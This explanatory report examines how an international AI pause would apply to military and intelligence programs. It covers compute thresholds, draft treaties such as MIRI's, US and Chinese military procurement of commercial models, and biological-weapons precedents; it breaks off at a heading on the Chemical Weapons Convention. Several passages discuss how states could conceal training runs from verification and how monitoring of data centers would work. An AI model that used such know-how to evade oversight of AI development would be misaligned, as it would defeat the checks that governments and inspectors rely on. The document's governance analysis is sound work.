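# State Military Programs Under an International AI Pause: Exemption, Concealment and Verification

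## What a pause would restrict and why armed forces matter

An AI pause is an agreed halt or slowdown in developing artificial intelligence above a stated level. Its advocates want governments to stop companies and laboratories from building more powerful general-purpose systems until researchers know how to make them safe. No international pause is in force, but the idea has spread from campaign groups into the AI industry. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

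A pause would depend on the states able to enforce it, chiefly the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. Both countries' armed forces want the technology these companies are developing, so the governments policing the companies would also command soldiers and intelligence officers with reasons to continue the work. An agreement might exempt military and intelligence programs, prohibit them but fail to detect them, or succeed in restricting them. Which outcome is likely depends first on what the pause would forbid.

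### What a pause would limit

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Developers make such a system by training it: a computer works through vast amounts of data and adjusts the system's internal numbers, its parameters, until it performs well. Running the finished model is known as inference. Both take computing capacity, or compute, and the usual unit for an amount of compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. (FLOPS, with a capital S, is a speed: operations per second.)

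One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if developers build it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, while smaller runs would be unrestricted. Models from before the agreement could stay in use, but nobody could use more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the proposed limit for a training run. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) would set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a trillion parameters, or any model likely to surpass GPT-4, and would exempt narrow systems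 such as those that read cancer images.

Sixteen Nvidia H100s, which are specialized AI chips, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s running at half their theoretical peak would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 FLOP in two years. On the same assumptions, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day. A cap on FLOP would therefore in practice restrict large collections of chips. Under the draft, any cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s would have to be in a declared facility, meaning one that the state has reported to the verifiers, and inspectors would monitor what the chips do.

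Capping training is not enough, because methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years and fall below the monitoring threshold. Their draft therefore also prohibits research that makes frontier training more efficient, which they concede is "controversial and normally a bad idea."

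Other proposals would restrict the use of AI models to automate AI research. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies do such research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. Under another of their options, companies might use at least 70 percent of their compute to run models for outside users and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for improving models in private. They wrote these rules for American companies but think most could also work internationally. An army that pays for access to a model would presumably count as an outside user.

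### Why most proposals count compute

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit a model's capabilities rather than the compute used to train it. But nobody can predict those capabilities with confidence before the model exists, whereas regulators can calculate training compute in advance and use it as a stand-in. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, call compute a pragmatic and indirect proxy for risk and propose that experts revise the limit regularly.

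Compute also lends itself to verification, the methods by which parties gain justified confidence that others are complying. The chips for a frontier training run fill buildings and come from very few suppliers, whereas an algorithm fits on a memory stick. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. The paper compares eight proposals that differ in many details, but nearly all of their measures concern who has chips and how the chips are used.

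A compute threshold can trigger requirements short of a ban. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposes using one to require outside testing. He adds that stricter controls may become necessary if AI comes to resemble weaponizable nuclear material.

Armed forces mostly run and adapt models that somebody else has trained, so a cap on large training runs would leave nearly all of that work untouched and restrict only the supply of better models. Existing thresholds, such as the 10^25 FLOP above which the European Union presumes "systemic risk", count only the compute used in training. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates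 that fine-tuning, the extra training that fits a model to a particular job, typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute.

### Exemption, concealment and monopoly

People who worry that a pause would not apply to the military often mean different things, each of which can occur without the others. An exemption is a rule that openly excludes an activity or actor from the prohibition. A concealed program is prohibited work that a party to the agreement does in secret. Under a state monopoly, only governments may develop or use the most capable AI.

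Suppose two states, Norland and Sudland, sign a treaty that bans training AI models with more than 10^24 FLOP but exempts national defense and licensed medical research. Norland's air force and a Norland drug company each train a model above the limit and announce it. The air force has used an exemption without hiding anything, and it has no monopoly because the drug company has an equally strong model.

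Without those clauses, the ban would cover everybody. If Sudland's intelligence service then trained a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP in an undeclared building, it would be running a concealed program that no clause permitted. But the model would be no better than ones that anyone could download before the treaty, so Sudland's government would have violated the treaty without gaining a monopoly on anything.

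Suppose finally that both states obey the treaty and nobody trains a model above the limit. Norland decides that the strongest model from before the treaty is too dangerous for the public, and reserves it for the army and a few ministries. The government now has a monopoly on that model inside Norland, without an exemption from the training ban or a secret data center.

In practice the three cases would probably overlap. An exemption for defense alone, if it lasted, would end in a monopoly, and an open defense program would be a convenient place to hide a forbidden one. They still need different remedies. Negotiators can delete an exemption clause, but finding a hidden training run takes verification, and Scher and colleagues count covert state-backed efforts by members among the main threats to their own draft. Neither remedy would help against Norland's government in the last case, because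 there is no clause to delete and nothing hidden to find.

### Why military AI is hard to separate from civilian AI

Earlier arms control often covered objects with no civilian use, such as missiles and warheads. Some military AI is similar, since a system that steers a drone swarm is plainly a weapon component. Some scholars hope to build on such differences. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, includes a proposal for an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications. This may work for applications, but it is much harder for the general-purpose model underneath, because the same model can translate both intercepted messages and hospital leaflets, and a developer trains it in the same way for both.

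The US defense department, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since late 2025, has made relying on such models official policy. On January 9, 2026, the secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memorandum ordering it to become an "AI-first" fighting force. In it, the Department of War (2026) attributes the military AI race to the pace of commercial innovation. Hegseth wants soldiers to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes a supplier's ability to deliver this a primary criterion for buying. The department will spend heavily on computing capacity and also plans to draw on the "hundreds of billions" that private investors are putting into the sector. Its contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use."

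None of the memorandum's seven lead projects is to train a frontier model. They cover areas such as drone swarms, battle management, simulation and office work. The memorandum also has classified annexes, so the public text doesn't show whether the department has a training program of its own. In the public text, Hegseth tells his staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment." Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

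The contracts support the same conclusion as the memorandum. For *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), Biddle obtained more than 400 pages of them through a lawsuit. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a deal worth up to $200 million to build prototypes, which became the basis of the tools now on the department's classified networks. The military does ask for changes, such as "minimal refusal rates," according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). But it receives an adjusted commercial model, which the companies' own engineers help fit to military work. Few people could replace these engineers. Scher and colleagues guess that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills for frontier research.

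The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic shows how much it depends on commercial AI suppliers. Anthropic wanted contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department refused and declared the company a supply chain risk. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the department had agreements with eight other firms for its classified networks. In September, Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him on the danger of relying on a single model that might not have "kept up with the frontier." The department could replace Anthropic within months because rival companies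 had comparable models for sale, but a pause would stop all of its suppliers from improving at the same time.

Evidence on China is thinner and comes mostly from tenders, the notices in which military units ask for bids. The best of it comes from McFaul and Bresnick, two analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who have reviewed thousands of AI-related procurement documents from three years. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, they found units of the People's Liberation Army asking for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and other companies. In August 2025, one unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system for translation, document writing and flight path analysis. Another notice, from Anhui Province, called for a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack."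 As far as the two analysts know, commercial laboratories, not the Chinese government, build the country's most capable models.

The military also tries to buy the same chips. In May 2025, an army research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, despite US export controls, to run DeepSeek and Alibaba models in research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures. A cluster of that size is the largest that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

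These documents are limited evidence. A tender shows what a unit wanted but not what it got, and secret purchases do not appear on public websites. McFaul and Bresnick argue for tighter chip controls, and they say they cannot judge how much the army uses American chips. Many of the notices require domestic technology instead. Still, other researchers have reached similar conclusions. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes defense companies winning contracts to build AI tools for the armed forces. In a report carried by the Taipei Times (2025), Reuters checked procurement notices and patents and found military affiliates seeking and using chips from the Chinese company Huawei, though it could not verify all of Jamestown's tenders.

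### What a halt on companies would do to armies

McFaul and Bresnick conclude that slowing China's commercial laboratories through chip controls would also slow the Chinese military, which buys from them. The same reasoning applies to a pause, in the United States as much as in China. For example, an order to field the latest model within 30 days of its release would achieve little if no one were releasing better models.

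A pause would affect armies gradually. They would keep the models they have and could go on connecting them to weapons, sensors and classified data. They have a good deal of room to do so. One US official told Vincent that twenty minutes with a commercial model at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. A pause would hardly affect older kinds of military AI. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai point out that American military AI used to consist of separate projects, such as image recognition and the control of unmanned vehicles. Systems that narrow mostly fall outside pause proposals. Armies would lose the steady arrival of more capable general models, and the loss would grow with each year of the pause.

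A government that did not want to bear this loss could keep using models that it withheld from everyone else, as Norland did, or it could train its own. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably do not exist yet, but could as governments come to see what is at stake. The public record from both countries fits this view, since neither army would need to buy so much from companies if it had something better. But a pause would make a state program easier to start, because data centers full of chips would stand partly idle and many of the few people who know how to train a frontier model would be looking for work.

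## How AI rules and draft pause treaties treat armed forces

The AI rules that governments have adopted so far mostly exclude their own armed forces and intelligence agencies. If a pause treaty included the same exclusions, a state could openly and legally train a frontier model for its army while forbidding companies to do the same. Draft pause treaties take a different approach, and the most detailed one would put a military laboratory under the same compute limits as a company.

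### Exclusions in existing AI law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the broadest AI statute in force, excludes AI systems sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Article 2(3)). The exclusion applies to anyone doing this work, whether a ministry or a private contractor. The same paragraph leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged.

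The AI Act's exclusion grew during the negotiations. In 2021 the European Commission proposed leaving out only systems for exclusively military use. The member states' governments added national security, which also covers intelligence services. The legal ground was Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Recital 24, in the Act's explanatory preamble, also justifies the exclusion for defense on the ground that public international law is the more suitable framework for rules on lethal force.

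Neither reason does much to justify exempting armies from a pause. The first is about whether the EU may regulate national armies, which would not be at issue in a treaty where states restrict themselves. The second is that military rules belong in international law, and a pause agreement would be international law.

Whether the Act covers a dual-use model, one with both civilian and military uses, depends largely on the word "exclusively." Suppose a company sells the same AI system to hospitals and to an army. Under recital 24, the company must comply with the Act because one of the system's purposes is civilian, but the Act does not cover the army's own use. If the army later lends a purely military system to a civilian rescue service, the Act applies to that use, and the rescue service must ensure the system complies.

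The Act also places duties on developers of general-purpose models, including safety evaluations for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer with civilian customers in Europe cannot escape these duties by also selling to a defense ministry. But a laboratory that trained a model for one army and never put it on the market would probably have none of these duties. No such laboratory is known to exist in Europe today, but a pause on companies would give governments a reason to set one up.

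The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and the party's own democratic institutions. A government may still choose to apply the treaty to such activities, but Article 3(4) places national defense outside the treaty altogether.

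The Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 already excluded national defense from the organization's work. The states negotiating the AI convention added the national security clause because they did not want a new treaty to apply to their intelligence services. The convention's explanatory report keeps dual-use systems within scope insofar as their intended purposes are unrelated to national security. Much as under the EU's rules, the same model can therefore be covered for one use and exempt for another.

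Paragraph 3 matters more for a pause, although it doesn't mention armed forces. It excludes from the convention most research and development on systems not yet available for use. The convention therefore barely regulates training runs, civilian or military, which are what a pause would limit.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both confined to the non-military domain. The panel writes assessments and the dialogue is a forum for discussion, so neither can bind anyone. The restriction follows the UN's usual division of labor, which leaves military technology to the Assembly's disarmament committee and to separate talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so any large military power can block a text, and the arrangement suits governments that would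 rather not discuss their programs. The panel can presumably study a general-purpose model's capabilities, since the model is a civilian product, but an army's use of it is outside the panel's remit.

All these exclusions depend on purpose, which can't be determined from a training run for a general-purpose model. If Norland and Sudland, the imaginary states from the previous section, had copied the EU's wording into their treaty, Norland could declare a run of 10^27 FLOP a defense project, finish it, and decide later what to do with the model. Because of the word "exclusively", the model would lose its exemption once a civilian ministry used it, but the treaty was supposed to prevent the model from being built at all.

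### Who the pledges of 2026 would bind

A text that never mentions armed forces is different from one that exempts them, and the effect of the omission depends on who signs. A treaty binds each state party as a whole, including its armed forces. Under the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, the conduct of any state organ counts as the conduct of the state. An army that violated a treaty with no military clause would therefore put its government in breach. A defense ministry is not a party to a pledge by companies, so it has no obligations under the pledge unless the text gives it some.

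Most of what people proposed or signed in 2026 was of the second kind or was not binding. In their July letter, AI company employees only asked the US government to prepare to coordinate an international slowdown. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. Such guidelines could cover state laboratories if both governments wanted them to.

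Anthropic's chief executive endorsed a slowdown on September 12. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps and noted that pacing "does not mean halting model training." In the first step, every frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic immediately committed to this. In the second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.

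Only the third step is addressed to governments. The United States and other democracies would "attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent this is possible," while taking the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously. That sentence sets no limits, and it neither includes nor exempts military programs. The first step would affect armies more in practice, because evaluators would examine the training pipelines of the models that armies buy, but they would have no access to a laboratory that the government ran itself.

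By November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) had restated the third step more specifically, as American coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls." The essay also outlines possible legislation that would require risk assessments and audits and set speed limits on AI that improves itself. Anthropic has long supported compulsory risk assessments for commercially released models. A law in those terms could miss an army's own model, which might never be released commercially.

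Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. A defense ministry could give the same reason for exempting its own programs from a pause. Anyone who thinks that American companies must keep going because China might not stop will find it hard to explain why the American military should stop.

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models: internal monitoring, a team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally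 binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) interprets the accord as Washington formally choosing self-regulation after a run of safety failures, with a vague reference to future laws.

The commander in chief of the US armed forces signed the safety agreement, but all of its controls are for companies to set up. It might still affect military work indirectly, because the first layer applies during deployment as well as training, and a commercial model on a classified network is deployed. But the companies also undertake to ensure that their models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways," which would not appear to cover a military cyber unit that deliberately uses a model to break into a foreign network.

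Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, a column in Pakistan's *Express Tribune*, complains that the accord does not regulate autonomous weapons and is not legally binding. Both points are fair, but omitting weapons is different from exempting them. The Department of War could cite an exemption to oppose its inclusion in a later law, whereas an accord that doesn't deal with weapons leaves the question open.

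According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on November 30 that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and go past each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. A government laboratory could presumably join, but it would not have to.

Agreements between Washington and Beijing are more likely to reach armies directly. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. On November 20, 2026, the press reported an understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI. Such understandings are political commitments that either leader can drop without breaking a treaty. They may also restrict how armies use AI without limiting what they train, as the 2024 statement did. On a more practical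 level, Amodei welcomes the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Mahmood doubts that the two countries will soon agree to anything stricter. By the estimates in the column, American laboratories are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and policymakers in Washington want to extend the lead to as much as two years before they negotiate. Mahmood adds that countries have reached strategic arms agreements either as equals or after the weaker side accepted a disadvantage because it could not win the race. Scher and colleagues admit that their draft treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI." If Mahmood is right about the history, an American government would try to keep some of that lead, and a military exemption would be an obvious way to do it.

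### Scope clauses in the draft treaties

Advocates of a pause have drafted several treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, published by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil in 2023, would ban the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. The ban explicitly covers both civilian and military development.

Miotti and three co-authors followed in 2024 with *A Narrow Path*, a plan to keep anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) for at least twenty years. It starts with national licensing and builds up to an international system. In 2025 Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would require rigorous oversight of AI development above a compute threshold. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if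 it found the risks unacceptable.

The fourth text is the November 2025 agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

| Draft | Main rule | How it would reach armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-cap treaty (2023) | No AI development above an agreed amount of compute | By name, together with civilian developers |
| *A Narrow Path* (2024) | No superintelligence for at least twenty years | Through a general prohibition, and through whatever each state writes into its licensing law |
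| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2025) | Oversight above a compute threshold, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Through a threshold based on compute, with safety institutes as overseers |
| Scher and colleagues (2025) | No training above 10^24 FLOP, and limits on research | Through duties on "each Party," with lighter checks at sensitive sites |

Where a plan relies on national licensing, each legislature has to decide whether its defense ministry needs a license, and the EU's experience suggests that many would exempt it. Oversight by safety institutes has a related weakness. Most institutes today are government bodies, so a national institute that wanted to pause its own army's project would have to overrule a more powerful part of the same state. A network that included foreign institutes would be more independent, but armies would find it harder to accept for that reason.

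The simplest way for a treaty to cover the military is to name it explicitly, as Miotti and Wasil do. General wording should have the same legal effect, since a state's army is part of the state, but a government that wanted to avoid the rules could claim that nobody had meant to include defense. Naming the military prevents that claim, but negotiators would then have to settle their hardest question in the first article, and some governments might leave the talks at that point.

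A state joining a treaty can weaken even a clear clause by attaching a reservation, a statement that it does not accept part of the treaty. International law allows this unless the treaty forbids it or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles, and the negotiators of a pause could copy that rule.

### What an army could still do under MIRI's draft

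The fifteen articles drafted by Scher and colleagues contain no military exemption. In Article I, each party undertakes not to develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means" and to prevent others within its jurisdiction from doing so. Under Article IV, "Each Party agrees to not conduct training runs above these thresholds," and it must not permit anyone else in its jurisdiction to conduct them. The commitments on each party's own conduct would be unnecessary if the draft covered only companies. Under Article II, unauthorized development beyond the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence," so an army that exceeded them could not defend itself by claiming a narrower aim, such as better translation.

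The limits are as follows. An H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to that of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Running a model from before the agreement | Allowed, but any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility |
| Training with up to 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without notice |
| Training a new model with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report and approval needed beforehand |
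| Further training of an older model with 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Report and approval needed beforehand |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, unless the agreement's technical body grants an exception |

The technical body could change these thresholds, subject to a veto by the United States or China. MIRI's *Summary* says the thresholds are meant to stop the training of superintelligence while leaving most household and personal use alone. A cluster of 16 H100-equivalents is about what a well-funded university laboratory owns.

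The first permission is the most valuable to an army. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the draft would let everyone who had them keep using them. The articles don't prohibit any particular military use, so soldiers could run the models to translate intercepts, plan supply routes, choose targets or write malicious code. The White House accord leaves weapons out in the same way. Scher and colleagues put limits on use in a separate, hypothetical sequence of steps toward the agreement. In the first step, the United States and China would promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, financial systems, healthcare networks or election systems.

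The case for letting armies run old models has weakened. Scher and colleagues based this permission on the models of August 2025, which did not obviously seem to them able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. They warned that this would change if governments waited, and that an agreement would then need controls on inference too. A year later Amodei wrote that AI was advancing drastically faster, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. An army that kept the models of late 2026 could assign thousands of copies to AI research. The draft prohibits much of that research no matter who does it, but inspectors would find the research harder to detect than a large training run.

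Armies could also adapt the models they already had. A unit with sixteen H100s could train a model on its own documents for about a week before reaching 10^22 FLOP, and it would not have to tell anybody. Whether larger jobs were allowed would depend on the compute used to train the original model, because fine-tuning takes up to roughly one percent of that amount. For DeepSeek-R1, one percent is 4 × 10^22 FLOP, which would be allowed with approval. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, it is 10^24 FLOP, ten times the limit of 10^23 FLOP, so an army could adapt the largest models only lightly.

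Under the draft, armed forces could train a new model without notice only if it took no more than about 10^22 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Better methods would make such a model more capable than one trained with the same compute in 2020, but Scher and colleagues describe models trained with 10^22 FLOP as innocuous so far.

A military laboratory training a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would face the same procedure as everyone else. It would have to report all its training code and data in advance and give the technical body's staff supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors on site would check that the code used only methods from an approved list, and both would have to approve in writing. The laboratory would also have to hand over copies of the model on request, including the finished one.

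Scher and colleagues expect some of the data to be classified. They propose logging all access, forbidding inspectors to take data away and protecting it against copying. Even so, it is hard to imagine the US Air Force or the People's Liberation Army showing the other country's inspectors what it plans to train a model on. Most armies would probably stay below 10^22 FLOP or give up on new general-purpose models, so the rules for this middle band would be close to a ban for them.

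Specialized systems would face fewer restrictions. Article VIII permits research on particular applications as long as it does not advance general cognitive abilities. Its examples are peaceful, such as drug discovery, climate modeling and robotics for specific tasks. But military research on better software for steering drones or recognizing ships would also qualify, because the test is the research's effect on general capability. The compute limits would still apply, though such software usually needs far less training than a frontier model.

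Other work would be harder to classify. A program that plans the movements of one kind of drone is an application, but one that learns to plan whole campaigns, with incomplete information and an adaptive opponent, may require advances that are useful for planning anything. A research division in the technical body would set the boundary and could move it.

The same article would end or restrict some research that defense agencies fund today. It covers methods that make general-purpose models much cheaper to train, methods that spread training over many unmonitored sites, and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. The division would classify each activity as banned or as allowed under monitoring. Parties must not conduct, fund, host or buy banned research, so a defense ministry could not get around the rule by giving the work to a contractor or an ally.

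The draft counts every supercomputer as a covered cluster, which would include the machines that nuclear weapons laboratories use to simulate warheads. In their commentary on Article VII, Scher and colleagues accept that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of military data centers. They would allow more automated checks there and less physical access for foreign inspectors, but would keep the same training limits. They admit that other states might see the different treatment as unfair, which could hurt the agreement.

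Article IV contains the closest thing to an exemption, a permitted-purpose clause, which allows otherwise banned work for stated ends. The head of the technical body may authorize exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and "other activities deemed safe," even for training above 10^24 FLOP. MIRI describes the exceptions more narrowly than the article does, as specialized training runs for purposes such as safety or medicine. The list does not include defense, but a model trained to drive civilian vehicles could also drive army trucks, and "other activities" could cover almost anything.

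The United States and China would each have a veto over every exception, so neither could get one for its own army without the other's consent. If they agreed to exempt each other's defense laboratories, the official in charge would still have to declare the work safe, but the two governments would appoint that official and could recall them.

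## Defensive research allowed under bans and funding pauses

A permitted-purpose clause makes the same act legal or illegal depending on why a state does it. Treaties against weapons research usually need one. Doctors keep dangerous microbes to make vaccines, and armies keep small amounts of nerve agent to test gas masks, so a treaty that banned every sample would leave people less protected. But a government can also use the clause to justify weapons work by describing it as defensive. How easily it can do so depends on what else the treaty requires, and the biological and chemical weapons treaties have very different requirements.

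### Intent as the test in the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. Under Article I, each party undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" the following:

1. germs, other biological agents and toxins, from any source, if they are "of types and in quantities that have no justification" on "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful" grounds;
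2. weapons, equipment and delivery systems that are "designed to use such agents or toxins" in war or for any other hostile purpose.

The Biological Weapons Convention lets a laboratory keep anthrax for protective or other peaceful purposes. It doesn't define "protective" or say how much is too much. It also has no inspectors, because negotiations on an inspection protocol failed in 2001.

Article I also doesn't mention research. A British draft of 1969 would have banned research aimed at producing the forbidden weapons, but American and Soviet diplomats left the word out of the final text, according to *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*. The paper also describes a 1970 attempt at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute to find features that separate offensive from defensive research. Telling them apart seemed possible, but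 the judgment depended largely on what one already knew or suspected about the country's whole program, so the reasoning was circular. In 1984 the international lawyer Richard Falk objected that a test of intent both invited abuse and concealed it. Tom Dashiell, who administered the American biodefense program at the Defense Department, replied that it would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a better definition.

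When President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, a White House memorandum still permitted research into their offensive aspects when "necessary to determine what defensive measures are required." A second memorandum, in 1975, listed the activities that the new Biological Weapons Convention allowed. Tucker notes in *Biological Threat Assessment* that the list included studies of the country's vulnerability but not the creation of new pathogens or new ways to turn them into weapons.

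### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

On September 4, 2001, the *New York Times* article *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) disclosed three secret American projects. Together, the projects imitated the main steps a state or terrorist group would take to build a germ arsenal.

The Central Intelligence Agency ran Clear Vision from 1997 to 2000. Intelligence officials feared that a small Soviet-designed germ bomb was for sale. When the agency could not find one to buy, it had a replica built, and the military contractor Battelle tested it. The stated purpose was to learn what damage the weapon could do. The replica had no fuse, and the testers filled it with a harmless substitute for germs.

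The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency ran Bacchus. Its experts built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment sold on the open market. They wanted to know whether terrorists could do the same and whether anyone could detect such a plant. This project also produced only harmless substitutes.

The third project, Jefferson, was a program of the Defense Intelligence Agency. In early 2001 the agency planned to recreate a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described in a journal, because Russia had not handed over a sample. It wanted to check that the vaccine American soldiers receive would work against the strain. On the day of the disclosure, the Pentagon said that nobody in the US government had made the strain yet, but that it intended to make it once the legal reviews were complete.

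The government argued that its work was legal because the intent was defensive. CIA lawyers had approved Clear Vision on that basis, and a White House lawyer who led a review by several departments reached the same conclusion. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001), the spokesperson Victoria Clarke said the convention permits work that is "purely defensive in nature" and allows "small, limited quantities" of a known agent. The phrase about quantities does not appear in Article I. When a reporter asked how much anthrax the department meant to produce, Clarke had no figure and promised to look for a better definition.

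The critics' best argument concerns the replica bomb. Article I's ban on germs makes an exception for peaceful purposes, but its ban on weapons does not. In *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, Enemark argues that "designed" describes an object, whatever its owner means to do with it. A rifle is designed to fire bullets even if someone uses it to stir paint. On this reading, Clear Vision broke the treaty even if everyone involved had defensive motives. A State Department official had made much the same case inside the government, arguing that the ban covered even a partial model.

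The United States had itself once emphasized design. When another party to the convention reserved the right to decide which equipment the ban covered, the United States objected that states should not decide this unilaterally. It said the ban covered an object only if its design showed that it could have no use except the forbidden one, or that it was intended to be capable of that use. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross, notes that few objects would meet these criteria. A copy of a germ bomb comes closer than most, although the CIA could reply that a device without a fuse was not capable of the forbidden use.

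Enemark cites James Leonard, the convention's chief American negotiator, for the view that the convention was never meant to legitimize delivery devices for defense, since a state could then build every component of a weapon. But Leonard told the *Times* that the secret research, as the reporters described it, was "foolish, but not illegal." American criminal law may have encouraged the view that such devices are allowed, because the statute that implements the convention exempts delivery systems with protective purposes, while the convention itself does not.

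The other two projects are harder to condemn. Enemark considers the legality of Bacchus questionable at best, because the plant was weapons-making equipment that lacked only the final ingredient. Jefferson comes closest to being lawful in this analysis, because it would have reproduced a known threat to test a defense against it.

No outside body ruled on these projects. Most of the people who judged them worked for the agencies that wanted to do the work. Former officials said that the Pentagon had not told the White House about the germ factory and that nobody had briefed President Clinton on any of the projects. The government also left them out of the biodefense declarations that parties to the treaty are supposed to exchange each year. Tucker thinks that Washington would almost certainly have accused Iran of violating the treaty if Iran had done the same work in secret.

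Other governments said little in public. In *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, Brugger quotes a European official who worried privately that the disclosures would make it easier for others to present their own work as legitimate biodefense. Some of the harm came from the secrecy. According to *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, an editorial published the same month, other states would generally be reassured to learn the location and general nature of such work through routine declarations. Learning the same facts from a leak helps officials who want questionable programs of their own.

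### Caps and inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention

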